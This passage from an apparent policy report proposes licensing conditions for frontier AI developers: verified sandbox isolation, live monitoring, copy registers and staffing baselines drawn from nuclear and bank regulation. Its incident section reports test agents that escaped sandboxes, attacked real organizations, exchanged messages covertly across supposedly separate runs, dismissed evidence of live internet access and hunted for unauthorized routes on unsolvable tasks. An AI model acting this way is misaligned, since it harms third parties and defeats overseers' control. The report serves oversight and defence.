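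A regulator would therefore have to commission its own assessment, and the methods aren't ready. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important security priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and built the test environments involved in Anthropic's incidents. They disclose this commercial interest, and independent reviewers examined the paper with it in mind. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US standards agency, offers a starting point for assessing data centers, but its recommendations are only basic.

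### What the 2026 incidents reveal about isolation

Three organizations disclosed serious failures during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. All three had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made the test environment much more important.

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of isolation that was assumed but never verified. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, without either company knowing, and they broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth, from January.

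Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. It also found that the models were reckless and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated repeat, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Better training evidently helps, but a 30% failure rate is far too high to do without isolation.

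OpenAI had tested its sandbox before its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The weak point was a software service that many sandboxes shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the service to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As the investigators understood it, the service's makers hadn't designed it to keep users from communicating. Testing each sandbox separately could easily have missed this route between them.

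The third case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately given its agents internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

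| Case | State of the isolation | Would a check before each run have helped? | What else might have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Assumed, but absent | Yes, almost certainly | Live monitoring of network traffic |
| OpenAI | Tested, but agents got around it | Only if it covered shared services, and perhaps not then | Stopping after the first warnings |
| AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose | No | A stated reason for access, limits on it and live monitoring |

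A high RAND security level at the developer's data center wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the tests ran in another company's environment and nobody was stealing weights. Even the level 5 draft doesn't yet include measures specifically for a misbehaving model, though many of its defenses would help against one.

### Prescribing equipment or requiring a test

A rule that prescribes equipment is a capacity requirement. For example, the level 5 draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such a rule, and builders know what to buy. But equipment can be present and still badly configured, as it was in DigiNotar's guarded server room. A detailed list may also discourage developers from using something better.

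A rule that requires the facility to pass a test is an outcome requirement for the building or sandbox. It lets the developer choose the equipment and can catch mistakes in how the parts fit together. Testing for an open internet connection is cheap and nearly conclusive, but testing whether a facility can resist theft by a state is neither cheap nor conclusive. No regulator can stage a practice attack with 1,000 experts and $1 billion, and a test against a hired team of ten shows only whether the facility can resist similar teams.

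Suppose such a team has a 40% chance of finding a serious weakness if one exists. A single clean result would then leave a lot of doubt. With three teams, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 78%, provided the teams don't tend to miss the same things. Each test also covers the facility only as it was that day. Developers have to keep retesting because several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap, as OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident.

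The license should prescribe equipment that takes years to build or can't be tested realistically, such as shielding, separate networks and physical limits on outgoing data. It should require tests for anything staff can change within a few hours, which includes most sandboxes.

### A worked condition for an isolated test environment

The following condition would apply to any test of a frontier model's hacking abilities in which the model's usual safeguards are reduced. It draws on the practices Anthropic now asks of outside testers and on OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts.

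*What must exist*

1. The sandbox has no internet access. It connects only to the server that runs the model, and the keys to that server stay outside the sandbox.
2. Runs that should be separate share no storage or software through which one could leave information for another.
3. A monitor follows the model's actions and network traffic during every run and can stop the run. A trained person is on call to respond.

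*How the developer proves it before use*

4. Before every run, an automatic check tries to reach outside addresses and other sandboxes. If any attempt succeeds, the run can't start.
5. Before using a new or changed design, people who didn't build it try to get out, and then have the model being tested try. They supervise the model closely, place the sandbox inside a second one without internet access, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds.
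6. Someone confirms that each task has a solution within the permitted limits.

*What suspends it*

7. Testing stops if a check fails, the monitor goes down, or anyone finds outside access or messages between separate runs.
8. Any other severe alert stops the affected run unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that it is false.
9. Testing resumes only after staff have found the cause and repeated the proof, and a manager outside the testing team has signed the result. The regulator gets a copy.

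The check before each run has to be automatic. If a person had spent ten minutes checking each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the work would have taken about 23,500 hours, or more than 13 working years. The developer should also regularly run the check on a decoy sandbox with a connection deliberately left open, because a broken check could report every sandbox as sealed.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, confirming that tasks have solutions matters for security as well as for test design. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed apparently kept looking for other ways.

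The rules on suspension might have mattered most at OpenAI. In late May, staff saw an agent exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced another alert to the tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests could continue. OpenAI discovered a serious compromise on July 5, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Under the condition above, the tests would have stopped after the May sighting, if the employees who saw it knew the rule and had the authority to act.

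The automatic stop should halt one run where possible, and all testing only when the fault could affect every sandbox, because false alarms would interrupt testing too. Suppose a developer runs 100 sandboxes and gets 50 false alarms a week, each causing a half-hour stop. If each alarm stopped one sandbox, the developer would lose 25 of its 16,800 weekly sandbox-hours, which is trivial. If each alarm stopped all testing, it could lose 25 of the week's 168 hours, and staff would soon be tempted to ignore the monitor.

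Some tests need the internet to be realistic. For these, the developer could apply for an exception, listing the sites the model may reach and the reason for access, and assign someone to monitor the test with the ability to cut the connection. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

Even with full compliance, a model could still escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A model might find a flaw that the people and models testing the sandbox had missed, so the condition also requires live monitoring and a way to stop the model quickly.

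The condition should apply wherever the model is used. A developer shouldn't be allowed to give a model with reduced safeguards to an outside tester whose sandbox hasn't been shown to meet the condition. This rule could shut out small independent evaluators, and a developer might use it as an excuse to keep critics away. A few approved sandboxes that any qualified evaluator could book would reduce both problems.

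### Finding and stopping every copy

Shutting down a model can be hard because a large developer may have many versions running for different teams. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29 it found another version, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

A license could require a register of every stored and running copy of a dangerous model, including partly trained versions. The regulator would test the register by naming a model and timing how long the developer took to stop every copy. An hour might be a reasonable target for models in internal use. Afterward, someone outside the responsible team would search the computing clusters for copies missing from the register. For a model with many customers, the test could be limited to a small part of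 the service, since a full shutdown might interrupt important software, such as a hospital's.

The register would also help prevent theft, because a developer can't guard a copy it has forgotten. RAND's list of attack methods includes finding an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data.

### Rented data centers and who holds the license

In May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed that the most capable models run only in licensed AI data centers, whose operators would have to demonstrate cybersecurity, physical security and a sound safety architecture. This was an early capacity requirement for frontier AI, but it didn't include specific standards. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the proposal, because it already operated some of the world's largest data centers and could meet such conditions more easily than a new competitor.

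The operator is the natural holder of a license for the building because it hires the guards, maintains the network and decides who can touch the machines. If six developers rent space at one site, the regulator can inspect the building once instead of six times. Each developer's own license would then allow it to train frontier models only at approved sites. Smith also considered a single license, issued at deployment, with conditions on how the developer trained the model. That would be simpler, but someone might steal the weights before deployment.

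Approval of the building wouldn't cover the developer's decisions about which employees can use the weights, where to keep the encryption keys and what code to run, so the developer's own license should cover those. The developer should also be responsible for any outside company that tests its models. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular suggests that all these arrangements should include a signed list naming one party responsible for each protection, such as keeping internet access off, and another that checks it.

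Whoever physically controls a rented machine may be able to read what is on it, and a contract can't prevent that. Some AI chips can encrypt a customer's data while working on it. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor for this protection, and that commercial designs don't aim to stop physical attacks on the hardware. A developer renting such chips has to trust the operator's staff, so the operator's license should require vetting of anyone with physical access to the machines.

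If an operator broke its conditions, suspending the whole site could cut off customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The regulator should be able to suspend only the frontier work there. The developer would still need somewhere safe to keep its weights, so its license should name a second approved site before training begins, preferably one with a different owner.

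## Checking and enforcing the requirements after the license is granted

Before it grants a license, a regulator can visit both data centers, interview the evaluators and confirm the balance of the shutdown reserve, but its findings will soon be out of date. If a fifth of a 40-person safety team leaves every year, only about 20 of the original members will still be there after three years. Managers may also take chips or money from the team to finish a product.

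An evaluation team can become too small without anyone leaving if the developer starts releasing more models. Fifteen evaluators who each work 220 days a year supply 3,300 person-days. If each model takes 300 person-days to test, they can test six models a year, which takes 1,800 person-days, but not twelve, which would take 3,600.

British inspectors audited Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, in 1998 after a digger cut through a power cable there. They found that four years of reorganization and contracting out had badly weakened the site's management and technical staff while its operator held a license.

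### Britain's control over organizational change

Every British nuclear site license now includes Licence Condition 36, which requires the operator to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation. *LC 36*, an April 2026 guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains how inspectors check compliance.

The operator's "nuclear baseline" is a list of every post that could affect safety, directly or indirectly, including managers and the people who supervise contractors. The operator has to justify the size of the organization from the work it must do, instead of assuming that the present size is right. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) adds that the calculation should allow for leave, training, sickness and time spent on other duties.

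The operator must then assess any change to its structure or resources that might affect safety. It classifies each change by the harm that could follow if managers planned or executed it badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives examples in four categories. The top category includes mergers and large-scale downsizing of an important safety function. The second includes a significant cut to a team with a safety role, and the third includes a small cut to a team. The lowest includes cuts to teams with little or no safety role.

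For significant changes, inspectors check that the operator prepared its proposal early enough to give ONR 20 working days' notice if required. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator can't resume without ONR's consent. Inspectors also search the register of changes for "salami slicing", in which an operator splits one large cut into several small ones.

ONR rarely audits an operator's finances after licensing. Its inspectors look instead for indirect signs that money is short, such as late maintenance, vacancies that stay open and unfunded improvements. An AI regulator could do the same, since unpatched servers and postponed tests would probably appear well before a financial problem showed up in a developer's published accounts.

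Under the British condition, ONR can stop a company from abolishing a post but can't prevent the person in it from resigning. The condition also sets no numerical threshold for "adequate", so an inspector has to argue each case. The Nuclear Institute's *Organisational Capability Working Group* identifies weak organizational capability as a common theme in disasters such as Bhopal and Fukushima, but that doesn't prove that the condition prevents them. Every licensed British site is subject to the condition, so there is no comparison group.

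### When falling capital triggers fixed steps

American bank law leaves less room for dispute over when regulators should act. *Bank Supervision*, a review that predates the current rules, found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. It concluded that they should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases it covered. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", under which regulators take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

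*Capital measures and capital categories*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), gives the thresholds for national banks as of July 2026. The first three ratios compare different kinds of capital with risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets. A bank must meet all four minimums to stay in one of the top two categories.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
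|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank is critically undercapitalized if its tangible equity is 2% of its total assets or less.

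Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally can't grow, buy another company or enter a new line of business. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

At the next level down, the regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares, dismiss senior managers or merge. The bank's senior managers can't receive bonuses without permission. If a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days to take it over and sell or close it. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents why that would be better and the FDIC, the deposit insurer, agrees. This exception lapses after 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again.

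The law seemed to work well at first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the number of banks classed as undercapitalized or worse fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. A strong economy accounted for part of the decline.

The financial crisis was a harder test of the process. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through it because of low capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that never went through it. This comparison leaves out the banks that recovered, so it understates the benefit somewhat. Regulators had earlier warnings, since more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases, they took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before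 the bank failed.

GAO's explanation is that capital is a late sign of trouble. Bad loans and bad management usually come first, and by the time they have reduced a bank's capital, the bank may be beyond saving. Regulators can treat a bank as one category lower because of an unsafe condition or an uncorrected poor rating for management, earnings, liquidity or asset quality, but they didn't use this discretion consistently.

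Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital never fell low enough to trigger any of the steps. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified concerns as early as 2018 both there and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, but had issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve began preparing one against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later. The FDIC estimated that the two failures cost its fund $22.5 billion.

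In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but hadn't adopted it by April 2023, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). In 2024, GAO took the recommendation to Congress (Reg Report, 2024). Drafters of AI rules can avoid this mistake by including several early triggers from the start.

### A ladder for an AI developer

An AI license could combine the British baseline with the American steps. Suppose a developer's approved baseline is 40 people: 15 evaluators, 10 people to staff two monitoring seats around the clock, 6 incident responders, 6 engineers who maintain the testing and monitoring systems, and a risk officer with 2 deputies. The lowest threshold below, 23 people, is the fixed minimum calculated earlier.

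| Competent people in post | What the license requires |
|---|---|
| 36 to 40 | Report vacancies every quarter |
| 32 to 35 | Notify the regulator within four business days, submit a recovery plan within 20, and get approval before moving anyone off the team |
| 28 to 31 | Start no training run larger than the last one, and get approval for each release |
| 23 to 27 | Start no frontier training runs, release no new models, get approval for executives' bonuses, and return to 28 people within 90 days |
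| Below 23 | Stop frontier training and all internal use of frontier models except safety work, while the regulator decides about models in public use |

In February, five evaluators leave for a competitor and 35 people remain on the team. The developer notifies the regulator and submits a plan to hire replacements. In March, its managers propose moving three of the team's engineers to a new product, and the regulator refuses.

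In April, three incident responders and another evaluator resign, leaving 31 people on the team. The developer can finish its current training run but can't start a larger one. In June, seven more people leave, including the three engineers whose transfer the regulator refused. The team is down to 24, and new training runs and releases stop.

The remaining staff can't do all the work. The seven evaluators supply 1,540 person-days a year, enough to test five models instead of six, and they can run only two three-person tests at once. The eight monitors can cover about 80% of the hours that two seats require, so one seat would be empty about 40% of the time. The developer has to borrow approved monitors from outside or reduce the service they watch.

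If the team is still below 28 people in September, the developer moves to the bottom step, even if nobody else has left. If the team recovers, the restrictions should end only after it has stayed above the threshold for a full quarter. Otherwise, the developer could borrow people for the day of the inspection. Bank law is stricter, since a parent company's guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four consecutive quarters.

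In addition to the headcount trigger, a developer should drop one step if its risk officer's post is empty for 30 days, if it misses a required test, or if it leaves a serious security flaw unfixed past the deadline. These events could reveal a problem while all 40 posts are still filled.

A developer may be right that AI agents now do the missing people's work, but it should have to prove this before it cuts the team. If the regulator had approved a baseline of 30 people in January, a team of 24 would have been at 80% of the baseline, and the developer would have reached only the first step, which requires a recovery plan.

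The percentages are guesses, because nobody has the data to set them. The ladder could also make a staff shortage worse, since a ban on releases might lead more people to leave. That is a good reason to make the early steps mild and quick.

### Who should do the checking

The developer is the cheapest source of information, since it can report vacancies, departures and the team's use of computing power every month. The regulator can check some of this against payroll records, which show how many people are employed but not what work they do.

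*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a system of developer reports, government examiners and private verifiers. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, including the share of AI output that people review, and would report any major change within four business days. They could be penalized for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

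In the first phase, government examiners would do all the other checking. One team would test models, and another would examine each company's safety practices, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers could join in later phases if the government certified that enough good ones existed. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, and government examiners would still do some of the work.

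ARI separates two questions, and the distinction applies well to capacity requirements. A private verifier could confirm that a developer has filled its 40 posts, but only the government could decide whether 40 is enough, because that is a judgment about how much risk the public should accept.

Some likely objections appear in an earlier critique of a different plan, a framework that OpenAI published in June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that developers would hire and pay their own auditors, and that hardly any qualified auditors exist. She thought that, with only about five frontier developers, government examiners might be faster to set up and more independent.

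ARI's plan addresses much of this by starting with government examiners. It would also route verifiers' fees through a government fund, rotate examiners and limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. But that limit can't be strict in such a small market. If a verifier has five clients and no other business, at least one of them must supply 20% or more of its revenue, and most verifiers would find it hard to fail a client that important.

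Using two verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If both rely on the same incomplete logs from the developer, the chance could be close to 30%. ARI would investigate when two examinations differed markedly, but that wouldn't catch errors that both shared.

Developers will probably object to ARI's rule that the required level of safety can never fall. ARI would allow looser technical standards if better methods kept the public just as safe. That could be difficult to prove, and a regulator might keep an obsolete staffing rule because dropping it looked risky.

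### What METR could establish from outside

METR has tested how much an independent evaluator can learn with a developer's cooperation. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed that version and a revised one received on March 3 (METR, 2026). It also studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator should require the same statement from every outside reviewer.

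In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that people hadn't intended. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

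METR also saw examples that don't appear in the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with good access can therefore find weaknesses that a reader of published reports would miss, which is a strong argument against relying on self-reporting.

METR's agreement that the risk was low shouldn't count as approval of the safeguards. That judgment could stop being true once Anthropic trains a more capable model. A license should require reviewers to state how much of their confidence depends on what a model can't do, and to repeat the review when those limits change. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, but a regulator could demand access from a developer with more to hide.

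### Raising the requirement after incidents and test results

Test results should change the baseline when they create new work. Suppose a model turns out to be much better at hacking than its predecessor, and a proper cybersecurity test now takes 120 person-days instead of 60. To finish in 20 business days, the developer needs six people on that test instead of three. Its baseline rises from 40 to 43, and the developer should have to fill the new posts before it releases the model.

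After an incident, the regulator should find out which task failed before it asks for more staff. If nobody was on duty to read an alert, the developer may need another monitor. If a monitor read the alert but had no authority to stop the run, a larger team would make no difference. The developer should submit a revised baseline within, say, 30 days, with a reason for each post it adds or leaves unchanged.

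Incident counts shouldn't set the staffing baseline, because a developer that had to hire more people for every incident it reported would soon report fewer. Planted test cases are a better guide. If the team misses three of ten planted alerts, the next step is to find out whether it lacked people, training or working software.

The regulator's own conduct needs the same scrutiny. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general usually has six months to report on what the supervisors did and how to prevent another such loss. An AI law could require a similar review after any incident that causes more than a set level of harm.

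### Paper posts, waivers and an outmatched regulator

In the worked case, the developer could appear to fill its sixteen empty posts by retitling product engineers. ONR tells inspectors that the people in filled posts must realistically be able to do the work. An AI regulator could interview a few people chosen at random, compare their calendars with their job descriptions and run an unannounced exercise at night. The developer could similarly keep its head of safety but remove that person from the board or executive team, which ONR lists as a change that can affect safety.

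Auditors may overlook posts that exist only on paper if the client is valuable enough. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. A verifier for frontier AI shouldn't be allowed to sell a developer anything but verification.

Governments may also exempt a company they consider too important to restrain. Bank regulators used emergency powers to help some large banks during the financial crisis because they feared that failures would undermine confidence in the banking system. A government that relied on one developer for defense, or saw it as essential to competing with China, would face similar pressure, and in a war there might be good reasons to grant an exemption. The law should allow waivers but make them difficult to grant and renew. As in bank law, a second agency should have to agree in writing,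 and the waiver should lapse after 90 days unless both agencies justify it again. Congress should receive a copy, and the developer should have to take other precautions while the waiver is in effect.

The regulator can also be short of people. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the FDIC's New York office had too few examiners for a dedicated Signature Bank team, so it finished some reviews late and never did others. An AI regulator should publish its own baseline and vacancies, and it can estimate its needs in the same way as a developer. To repeat every test at five developers that each release six models a year, it would need:

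5 × 6 × 5 × 60 = 9,000 person-days

That is about 41 people, and eight resident examiners at each developer would add 40. At $500,000 each, all 81 would cost about $40 million a year. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. That budget might be large enough, but ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

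Many of the best candidates for examiner jobs will have worked for the developers and may hope to return. Khan considers some movement between the regulator and the developers almost unavoidable and recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep people off cases involving a former employer. GAO found in 2024 that rotating the FDIC managers who oversee large banks could keep them from getting too close to the banks' executives. The drawback of rotation in AI is that a new examiner may need months to understand a developer's systems.

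The law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's June plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish testing it in time. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. If the regulator is late in deciding on a license renewal, the existing license could continue for 60 days, but the developer couldn't do larger training runs during that time.

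### What a suspension would mean for models in use

When a developer loses part of its safety team, the regulator should check which posts are empty before deciding what customers can keep using. Without evaluators, the developer can't safely release new models, but the models it has already tested don't immediately become more dangerous. If the staff who monitor use have left, however, nobody may notice when criminals start to misuse those models.

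In the worked case, the developer had 24 people and one monitoring seat that was often empty. During the unstaffed hours, it could keep its chatbot running but switch off autonomous agents. If that didn't reduce the risk enough, it could stop accepting new customers or move all its customers to an older, less capable model that needs less monitoring. The license should require the developer to keep such a model ready, since preparing one in an emergency would take time.

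A complete recall should be reserved for models that are causing severe harm or are likely to. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could order a recall with immediate effect, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the evidence, up to a fixed limit. These limits protect developers from an arbitrary shutdown, but a hospital that depends on the model might still lose it without warning. Developers should keep a list of customers whose services affect people's safety and test how quickly each could switch to an alternative.

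The suspension also has to cover the developer's internal use, as ARI's would. Otherwise, the company could withdraw a model from customers and use the same chips to run it for internal research, which outsiders would see even less of.

If the developer can no longer run its models safely, the regulator could appoint another license holder to operate them in the same data center, much as a receiver takes over a bank. The shutdown reserve would pay for this at first. The arrangement would need careful limits, because the new operator would probably be a competitor with an interest in how the models work. A suspension could not recall weights the developer had already published.
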